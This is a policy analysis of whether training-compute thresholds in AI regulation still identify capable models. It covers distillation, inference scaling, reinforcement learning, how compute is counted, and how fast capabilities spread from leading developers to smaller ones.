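Distillation seems to help even more at smaller sizes. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores. A later attempt with a different 7-billion-parameter model reached 22.3 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5 per cent, though it started from a newer base model, which may explain part of the gap.

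### What the student does not learn

The 32-billion-parameter student still scored 3 to 9 percentage points below R1 on each test. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, had much more uneven results. It scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, against 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model that doesn't reason at length before answering. But on the science questions it scored 33.8 per cent against GPT-4o's 49.9 (random guessing would give 25). In programming, it scored about half as high as GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench (16.9 per cent against 32.9) but earned a higher rating on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site (954 against 759).

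A likely explanation is that 800,000 examples can show a small model how to work through a mathematics problem but can't supply the broad knowledge it never absorbed in pre-training. Erben and colleagues report a similar pattern on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Fine-tuning on synthetic data (text written by an AI model) raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Small models still appear to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects.

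A student model's narrow abilities are only partly reassuring for a regulator. Those abilities could still be dangerous ones, and the developer influences what the student learns by choosing which questions to put to the teacher.

Distillation also helps developers who are catching up more than those at the frontier. DeepSeek expects that progress beyond existing abilities will still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos cite comparable results for "reincarnation", which reuses a trained reinforcement-learning agent to train a new one. Reuse cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new agent only had to match the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to surpass it. In a related technique, kickstarting, the student learns from expert agents but can surpass them. One kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about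 a tenth of the steps and eventually beat its final performance by 42 per cent.

Pistillo and Villalobos adopt a saving of up to about 10x for all these techniques. For distillation, that figure comes largely from comparing the student with its teacher, which is often much larger and somewhat better. For setting a threshold, the relevant comparison is with an equally capable model trained without a teacher. They cite an experiment that made this comparison, in which the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a saving of 2.5x. The saving will vary with the task, but 10x looks high as a general allowance.

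### Whose compute counts

The compute used to produce the 32-billion-parameter R1 student depends heavily on which steps are counted. The table uses the same assumption as the earlier DeepSeek estimate, that an H800 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The first row is an upper limit, which assumes that every example had the maximum length of 32,768 tokens and that DeepSeek trained on each example three times.

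| Computation | Reported scale | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 800,000 examples | At most 1.5 × 10²² |
| Generating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 chip-hours | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning for R1 and its forerunner, R1-Zero | 142,000 chip-hours | 2 × 10²³ |
| Training DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base | 2.788 million chip-hours | 4 × 10²⁴ |

The four rows add up to nearly 300 times the first row alone. Neither figure includes Alibaba's pre-training of the student's base model.

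The EU AI Act's threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to methods meant to make a model more capable before its release, and gives fine-tuning, pre-training and the production of synthetic data as examples. On this reading, the first two rows count toward the threshold, and the Commission's guidelines also include synthetic data generation. The recital's examples do not include the teacher's own training, which is by far the largest item.

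Erben and colleagues would count less compute. They propose excluding a doubtful computation if it neither directly updates the final model's parameters nor creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. Most synthetic data generation does neither, because a developer can store the data and use it to train other models. They therefore recommend excluding the compute used to generate reusable data, while acknowledging that Recital 111 supports counting it.

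The study gives strong practical reasons for excluding the compute used to generate training data. A developer might generate ten answers and keep the best, or a hundred and keep one, so identical data sets can take very different amounts of compute to produce. One public collection, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Counting generation would also treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys the same data, although both end up with the same model.

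Leaving generation out can nevertheless distort the total. Counting only active parameters, the rules of thumb for inference and training give:

generation cost / training cost = teacher's parameters / (3 × student's parameters)

This hardly matters for the R1 student, because 7 × 10²¹ FLOP is tiny compared with the compute used to pre-train a modern 32-billion-parameter model. But suppose a developer pre-trained such a model entirely on text from a 200-billion-parameter teacher, using each token once. Generating the text would take about twice as much compute as training on it, so including generation would triple the total. If the developer kept only a tenth of the generated text, generation would take about 20 times as much compute as training.

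Erben and colleagues do count the compute used to produce soft labels, though for a teacher that stays fixed they include only the compute used to run it. But a fixed teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student, and a developer could store and reuse them just like written answers. Under the two questions, they would then seem not to count. The case for inclusion is stronger when the teacher assesses text that the student has just written, because those probabilities are specific to the student. The study's annex lists the attribution of distillation compute as an open problem, and a rule would need to specify whether inclusion depends on the form of the teacher's output or on its dependence on the student.

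### Modified and combined models

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B used at most 79 billion tokens, so it would pass one third only if Alibaba had trained the base model on fewer than about 240 billion tokens, and developers typically train models of that size on trillions.

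Pistillo and Villalobos suggest 15 per cent as the point at which fine-tuning should count towards a threshold. They derive it from the Chinchilla scaling data, in which loss falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15). Random variation in the loss is about 1 per cent, so they look for a drop of 2 per cent, which is large enough to be a real improvement:

required increase in compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4 per cent

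By the same formula, the Commission's one-third limit corresponds to a drop in loss of about 4 per cent. Most routine fine-tuning would fall below both limits. But the formula describes further training on ordinary text, and distillation can improve a particular skill with far less compute. The GSM8K model gained 23 percentage points from 2 per cent extra compute, which is below both limits.

California's SB 53 counts such modifications with no minimum share. This avoids having to set a cutoff, but the law still doesn't count a teacher model's compute.

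Developers can also reuse parameters directly. In model expansion, they add new parameters to a trained model and continue training, which saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute in experiments collected by Pistillo and Villalobos. When a developer merges several models with a common base, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the separate training of each model. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, they would count only the largest component, because they argue that combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. Ten components of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP rather than their sum, 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues accept that regulators may have to revise this rule if developers exploit it.

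### Two proposals for counting the teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to cover distilled models under a compute threshold. Under the first, a student would fall under the rules whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold. Regulators would not have to estimate how much compute distillation saved, but the rule would treat a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters like a leading one if both had learned from the same teacher. It would also not cover models distilled from R1, because on the estimates above R1 itself took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. And regulators would have to know which model was the teacher, which is difficult when the student's developer bought the data or collected it from the web.

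The second proposal is a lower threshold for models made by distillation. If distillation reduces training compute by 10x, the European threshold would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP and the American one to 10²⁵. A 32-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about 5 trillion training tokens, so the lower thresholds could cover models like those distilled from R1. The proposal depends on a workable definition of distillation. If any AI-written text in the training data counted as distillation, the lower thresholds could apply to almost every developer. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organizations with models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but they expected that cheap distillation might increase the number considerably.

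Under both proposals, lawmakers must also decide how to treat teacher models that a company trains but never releases. If duties begin only when a model reaches the market, a large internal teacher may not be covered even while its smaller student is on sale. A law could attach duties to the teacher's training or internal use, but the regulator would then need a way to learn that the model exists.

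Erben and colleagues put less weight on perfecting the compute count, because the Commission can still designate a capable model below the threshold. This approach is more direct for distilled models, since tests of the student measure what it has learned regardless of who trained the teacher. However, the Commission can run those tests only once the student exists, and if the developer has already published the parameters, designation cannot recall the copies.

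## Inference scaling and the limits of training thresholds

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else used before the developer's own training run began. Inference scaling adds compute after the run has ended. A finished model often gives better results when it runs for longer on each task, but thresholds based on training compute don't count this extra compute. The law therefore treats two users as using the same model even if one uses a thousand times as much compute on a question as the other.

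Suppose a model has 10¹¹ active parameters and writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. By the rule of thumb for inference, one answer takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵ = 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

A billion such answers take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold. Training the model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The rule of thumb undercounts here because relating each new token to a long text takes extra computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives this extra computation per token as 2 × layers × width × length of the preceding text. For a model with 100 layers, each 9,000 numbers wide, and an average of 50,000 preceding tokens, this adds 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to the basic 2 × 10¹¹, an increase of 45 per cent. Many newer models use forms of attention that need less computation, so the simple rule is close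 enough for what follows.

The total compute for a billion answers mostly measures how popular the model is. Capability depends on the compute used for each task, and one answer in this example takes about a 300-millionth of the training compute. A user with a single important question could use far more compute on it without coming near the amount used in training.

### Ways to spend more compute on a task

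The simplest method is longer reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer and can build on or correct earlier steps as it goes. Ordinary models do this to some extent when a user asks them to think step by step. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rose with the compute it used per question.

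In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same problem many times and the developer keeps the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding within about 300 attempts. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a good answer. Automatic tests can check a computer program, and software can check a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for a business plan. Without a checker, a developer can take the model's most common answer, but this fails whenever that answer is wrong.

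Search uses compute more selectively, by exploring a tree of partial solutions, estimating which branches are promising and extending those. Developers can also run several copies of a model as agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps. The copies may divide the task or try different approaches. The compute used grows with the number of agents and how long each one works.

All these methods tend to have diminishing returns. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues set out to explain a pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If ten times as much compute adds five percentage points, the next five points take a hundred times the original amount.

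### How much training compute inference can replace

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), from Epoch AI, is the standard early study of this trade-off. It examines how far a developer could change either training or inference compute and hold performance constant by changing the other. The table converts its main results into plain multiples.

| Technique | Where tested | Training compute | Inference compute |
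|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | Language | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning (removing unimportant parameters) | Images | About 10 times more | About 10 times less |
| Tree search | The board game Hex | Up to 40 times less | Up to 40 times more |
| Repeated sampling, costly checking | Code and mathematics | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Code and mathematics | 1,000 times less | 1 million times more |

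Pruning a model and training a smaller model on more data both use extra training compute to reduce the compute needed for each later answer. A company with many users has good reason to do this. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, far more than the Chinchilla study would recommend for models of their size. The extra training compute can push a model over a threshold even if it is no more capable than a larger model trained with less compute.

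The amount of search needed to replace training compute also depends on the level of performance. In Hex, weaker players could cut training compute by a factor of 10 with about 40 times more search, while stronger ones could cut it by a factor of 40 with only about 13 times more. Near perfect play, the trade-off disappeared because training alone could not reach that level.

For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected a developer to be able to cut training compute by a factor of about 10 by using 10 to 100 times more inference compute. They thought combining techniques might cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but rarely more, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They expected few economically important tasks to allow the millionfold trade in the last row.

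*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found a similar limit on mathematics problems. On problems that a small model sometimes solved, extra inference could make it outperform a model 14 times larger at the same total compute. On the hardest problems, more pre-training worked better.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on public test results from models of the reasoning era. The paper came out of a fellowship at MIRI but does not represent MIRI's own position. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

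Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference (a factor of 25) for one order of magnitude less training, but the token counts give a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Token counts also overstate how much more computation the smaller model needs, because it does less per token. If it had a third of the parameters, as the Chinchilla study would suggest for a tenth of the training compute, 14 times as many tokens would take less than five times as many operations. Most of the training figures are outside estimates, so these rates are imprecise, but they all fall within or below the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave in 2023.

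### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew the consequence for regulation in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published that February. His argument against training thresholds runs roughly as follows:

1. Scaling up pre-training is bringing smaller practical gains, perhaps because developers are running out of good text.
2. Developers will therefore improve their systems by scaling up inference.
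3. More inference can replace more training at a reasonable rate and over a wide range.
4. A model trained below a threshold can then perform like one trained above it.
5. Regulators cannot easily fix this by counting inference, because the result would depend on how someone uses the model.

For the exchange rate, Ord suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude:

training equivalent = pre-training + 0.7 × inference

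Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference than usual. Increasing inference by four orders of magnitude counts as increasing training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. He concludes that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of setting thresholds on training compute.

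The claim about pre-training affects how strongly developers will turn to inference, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if pre-training keeps improving, someone can still run a model trained below the threshold for longer. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla also largely agree on the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Ord's 0.7 is almost exactly the inverse of Ruiloba Portilla's 1.4, although Ruiloba Portilla presents that figure as a reason to worry less.

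The weak point is the assumption that the exchange continues over four orders of magnitude. Ord acknowledges that many techniques plateau, after which extra compute adds nothing. His main evidence that developers are overcoming these plateaus is the performance of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored between 76 and 88 per cent, using up to 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini. Earlier reasoning models had scored between about 8 and 32 per cent.

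That comparison mixes extra inference with better training, because o3 and o1-mini are different models. Comparing o3's two settings is more informative. According to figures in Ord's (2025) thread on the cost of o3, the more expensive setting cost about 150 times as much as the cheaper one. It scored 12 percentage points higher, a much smaller gain than the one across the whole chart.

Ord's revised version for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, is more cautious. In the February abstract, he used the word "derail" for the effect of inference scaling on training thresholds. In the October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he uses "potentially undermine". He keeps the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP acting like one trained with 10²⁷, but adds that regulators need not abandon thresholds. This is because highly trained models also benefit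 from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

The October version gives the exchange rate as a range, with ten times more inference worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. The example turns out very differently depending on the rate and on where the gains stop:

| Assumption about 10,000 times more inference | A model of 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one of |
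|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase is worth 10 times the training | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| The 0.7 rule | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Each tenfold increase is worth 3 times the training | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Gains stop at the equivalent of 100 times the training | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Gains stop at the equivalent of 10 times the training | 10²⁵ FLOP |

All five results reach the European threshold, and three reach the American one. Ord's conclusion about thresholds therefore holds even if the effect is much smaller than in his example, at least for models that start within a factor of about 10 of the threshold.

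His point about the most capable systems supports a narrower use of thresholds. If extra inference helps all models, a training threshold can still identify the leading ones. But it cannot guarantee that every model below it lacks a particular dangerous ability, because some of those models may reach that ability by using more inference.

### How far a small model can go

Ruiloba Portilla examines the plateaus directly, motivated by a treaty proposal from MIRI's governance team that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's safety would depend on the most that anyone could get out of a model trained at that limit.

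The analysis covers four tests of science, mathematics, broad expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. It sorts models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they used. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Among models released in each half-year, scores levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of tokens. The number of tokens that gave the best scores has generally grown over time, so newer models can use more inference before their scores plateau.

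Two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every reasoning setting. It gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model tended to gain more on harder tests. Each of these rates was estimated from only two reasoning settings per model, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

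This is decent evidence that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can't match one trained with 10²⁷ just by reasoning for longer, but weaker evidence about inference scaling in general. The plateaus come largely from comparing different models, some of which may produce long outputs because they can't easily solve the problems. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with selection, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found by far the widest range.

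Ruiloba Portilla also cites a more modest gain. On some tests, reasoning models perform as if they had been trained with ten times as much compute. At that rate, the example model of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the European threshold, but its legal status would not change.

Another reply to Ord is that extra inference needs a strong base model to be effective. With repeated sampling, a model with a one in a hundred chance of success on each attempt needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while a weaker model with a one in a million chance needs about 3 million. A model that lacks essential knowledge may never succeed.

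How strong the base model must be depends on the task. Erben and colleagues cite research suggesting that reasoning improves markedly across a range of tests at around 1.6 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold. Dangerous tasks may well require much more compute, but nobody has shown that the amount matches a legal threshold.

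Erben and colleagues don't count inference by downstream users toward compute thresholds aimed at developers. This is reasonable, because a developer can't know before training how long every later user will run the model. But it means the thresholds have to be supplemented by tests of what a model can do with a lot of inference compute. According to Ord, developers following the European code of practice for general-purpose models are already supposed to take inference compute into account. But the code's risk assessments are for models that the law already classes as posing systemic risk, so a model that falls below the threshold can also avoid the tests.

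### Inference during training

Developers also run models at length as part of training, and this computation does count toward training thresholds. In reinforcement learning, for example, generating attempts may take most of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include it because its purpose is to change the model, and the European and state rules include it too.

Even so, a threshold detects growth in reinforcement learning poorly while it is a small part of the total. Consider a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training:

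| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²² FLOP | 5.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1% |
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9% |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 50% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 91% |

If reinforcement learning starts at about 1% of pre-training compute, a hundredfold increase only doubles total training compute, but a further tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Developers can therefore improve a model's reasoning substantially before the total changes much, but only until reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training.

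Some developers may already use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord cites reports that xAI did roughly this for Grok 4, at about 10²⁶ FLOP, but he thinks it brought little improvement. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training used about 20 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's total compute, though the chip-hours DeepSeek reported imply nearer 5 per cent. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord guessed that developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training.

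These figures weaken the case for simplified counting. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training would have left out half of Grok 4's compute. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 per cent of total compute. By DeepSeek's own figures, this rule would exempt the reinforcement learning that turned its base model into R1. Erben and colleagues recognise the problem and would let regulators ask for details of any small but important step.

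Because of this shift, a more capable model can have used less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February, although GPT-5 was generally the more capable model. It attributed the drop to new reasoning methods, which made extra post-training on a smaller model a better use of compute than another very large pre-training run. Applying the same methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time and compute than OpenAI could spare while competitors were releasing their own models. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, because growth in post-training would soon push total training compute up again. OpenAI hasn't published either model's training compute, so the comparison relies on outside estimates.

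Developers can also use inference during training to generate synthetic data. They can run a reasoning model at length on mathematics or programming problems, check the results automatically and add the best ones to the next model's training data. Forethought's essay treats this as the less disruptive case because, if better data lets developers resume scaling up pre-training, training compute becomes a better guide to capability again.

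Repeating the process could have a larger effect. In iterated distillation and amplification, a developer improves a model's answers with extra inference, trains a new model to produce similar answers directly, and then starts again from the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in this way:

1. The current network played 25,000 games against itself, using thousands of calls to the network to search ahead.
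2. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the winner of each game.
3. The improved network guided the search in the next round of games.

After 40 days and 29 million games, played in about 1,160 rounds, the system with search had an estimated rating of 5,185. The best human players rate in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network still reached 3,055, roughly professional level, so training had built much of the benefit of search into the network itself.

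It is uncertain whether this would work as well for language models. The rules of Go determine who has won, but most questions put to a language model have no such automatic check. Ord notes in the October version that no laboratory is known to have made the full cycle work for language models, which he considers a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla finds only indirect evidence. Models are shrinking by about 40 per cent a year relative to the size the Chinchilla study would recommend, which makes long reasoning cheaper to produce. That would help a company run such a cycle, but the cost of serving customers could also explain the trend.

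If a company did succeed, a threshold that counts all training compute would probably cover the result, but the timing of oversight would be a problem. Ord says the European rules require oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market, so the company could go through several rounds internally before outsiders learned how capable its models had become. The AI Act does require a company to notify regulators within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, but it is less clear how far that helps with a model the company never intends to sell.

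### The cost of heavy inference

Unlike extra training, extra inference at deployment has to be paid for again with every task. After training a large model, a company can use the same chips to run many copies of it, perhaps millions according to an estimate by Dario Amodei that Ord cites. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first systems to match human workers at some job might then cost more than the workers, which would give governments some time to study the systems before they spread.

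Chips are scarce enough for this to matter. Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, though supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold.

The cost also gives companies with many users a reason to keep training large models. Forethought's essay considers a company that spends most of its compute on deployment. Under the usual scaling recipe, ten times more pre-training makes the model about three times larger, so total costs rise about threefold. Ten times more inference per answer raises total costs nearly tenfold and, by Ord's rule, improves performance less. A company serving millions of people is therefore unlikely to stay below a threshold by training a small model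 and running it for a very long time on every request.

How long these costs will last is disputed. Ord has argued that inference costs will persist because companies cannot spread them over many users, as they can with training costs. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarizes his further claim that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pre-training or inference. If so, developers will find it hard to reduce inference costs through more training.

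Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply from February 2026, accepts much of this analysis but makes two objections. First, the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly, so an answer that is expensive today may soon be cheap. Second, the evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is thin, and methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

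The price data support the first objection. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The post's own calculation, which accounts for the number of tokens each model uses, finds that the cost of running a broad set of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average, excluding one extreme case, is 27. At that rate, an answer that costs 100 times too much today would become affordable in about 17 months. If prices fell by a factor of 9 a year, it would take just over two years.

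The price of existing AI abilities can fall while the cost of getting the newest ones as soon as they appear rises. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises this possibility for agents, which can complete increasingly long tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that the relevant measure is an agent's cost relative to that of a person doing the same work. It found no increase in that ratio across successive leading models, at the length of task each could complete half the time. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that agents could complete doubled about every three months.

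On this evidence, Epoch AI and Redwood Research have the stronger argument about cost. That is a problem for training thresholds, because the cost of heavy inference is one of the things that keeps small models from replacing large ones. If that cost mostly disappears within a year or two, it will only delay the replacement.

Even now, the amount of compute needed is little obstacle to someone who wants to do only one harmful task. Suppose the example model makes 10,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long. That takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 14 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier for training. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, but even at a tenth of that speed, a server with eight H100s would finish in less than a day. It is harder to know which attempt has worked. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often test each attempt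 automatically, while someone designing a pathogen would need a laboratory. Thresholds are therefore likely to lose their value sooner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

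## Who gains when AI needs less compute

When a given capability takes less compute, smaller developers can build what only the leading companies had before, and the leaders can use the same improvements to build something better. A dangerous ability is therefore likely to spread, but a large company that regulators can identify will probably have it first. How much this helps regulators depends on how soon other developers follow.

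### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in training. Current chip prices determine how many operations b the money buys, and current algorithms determine the performance p that those operations produce:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

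Both functions improve over time, which shifts the whole curve of performance against investment to the left and upward. Any given level of performance therefore costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). Every developer also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Lower training costs can widen access a great deal. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips, which widen access but do not bring a model below a compute threshold, because training still takes the same number of operations. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations, so they widen access and can also bring a model below a threshold.

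Pilz and colleagues illustrate how a capability spreads using three kinds of developer: a large investor trying to build the best models, a secondary company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. All three keep their budgets constant, and a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first, nobody can reach that level. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the secondary company, and finally the individual or small group. By then, the large investor's models are far beyond that level and may have a further dangerous ability, Y, that nobody else can reproduce.

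If everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, the wait is

years = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(yearly gain per dollar)

Suppose Capability X costs $100 million when the leader first reaches it, and chips give 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year. The table shows the wait for two rates of algorithmic progress.

| Developer | Budget | Wait if algorithms improve 3x a year | Wait if they improve 10x a year |
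|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor | $100 million | None | None |
| Secondary company | $10 million | 19 months | 10 months |
| Individual | $10,000 | 6.4 years | 3.5 years |

When the secondary company reaches Capability X, the leader's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 billion at the start. Faster progress lets the secondary company reach Capability X sooner, but the leader stays ten times ahead in effective spending. In practice, leaders have also increased their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite about $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported $100 million at most for GPT-4 in 2023.

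### Using the time before a capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. During this time, the leading developer can test how serious the danger is and warn the government. It can also use its model for defence, for instance to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A company with more chips can run more copies of its model, even when that model is hardly better than others.

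Defence of this kind doesn't work against every threat. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. In such cases, governments can use the time to restrict what else an attacker would need, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Developers could also agree to pause, but a pause becomes harder to maintain as more of them become able to continue.

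If the leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them, the ability spreads immediately, however much the model cost to train, and there may be no critical period. The argument also requires that extra compute keeps improving models, and that leaders adopt better methods at least as quickly as followers and check their own models for dangerous abilities.

Leading developers have advantages in adopting better methods. They employ many of the best researchers, publish less than they used to, and some design their own chips. Some methods also help large models more than small ones, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs showed. But developers with a lot of compute do not always use it well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, took about an eighth as much. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the Epoch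 Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the scores overlap, but there is no sign that the extra compute put Grok 4 ahead.

New methods can also spread quickly. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. It is therefore safer to expect a new general ability to come first from one of several large investors than from the biggest spender in particular. Even this doesn't hold for specialised models, which can need far less compute. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and that similar tools could help someone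 develop a biological weapon.

The assumption that leaders look for danger is weaker, because it depends on their choices. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. Inference scaling makes this more likely, since a short test can miss what a model does over a much longer run. Outside testing helps. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and international warnings followed. In that case, testing and disclosure worked roughly as Pilz and colleagues hoped, at least up to the warning stage.

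### Will the leaders keep their advantage?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) more directly challenge the remaining assumption, that extra compute keeps improving models. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, they argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the advantage of spending more. They compare a leader whose investment grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year.

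By the usual scaling law, the difference in prediction error between the two developers after t years is

gap = A × [(g_a g_h)ᵗ C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_a g_h g_i)ᵗ C₀]^(−α)

Here g_a, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and the leader's investment. C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP, and the scaling law gives A = 1,070 and α = 0.155. The table applies the formula to the error above the irreducible minimum.

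| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's error | Leader's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending 340,000 times as much by the tenth year. The leader has already removed most of the error, so more spending helps little, while the meek developer is still improving. The timing depends heavily on the exponent α. With the smaller value that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, the peak comes after roughly a decade.

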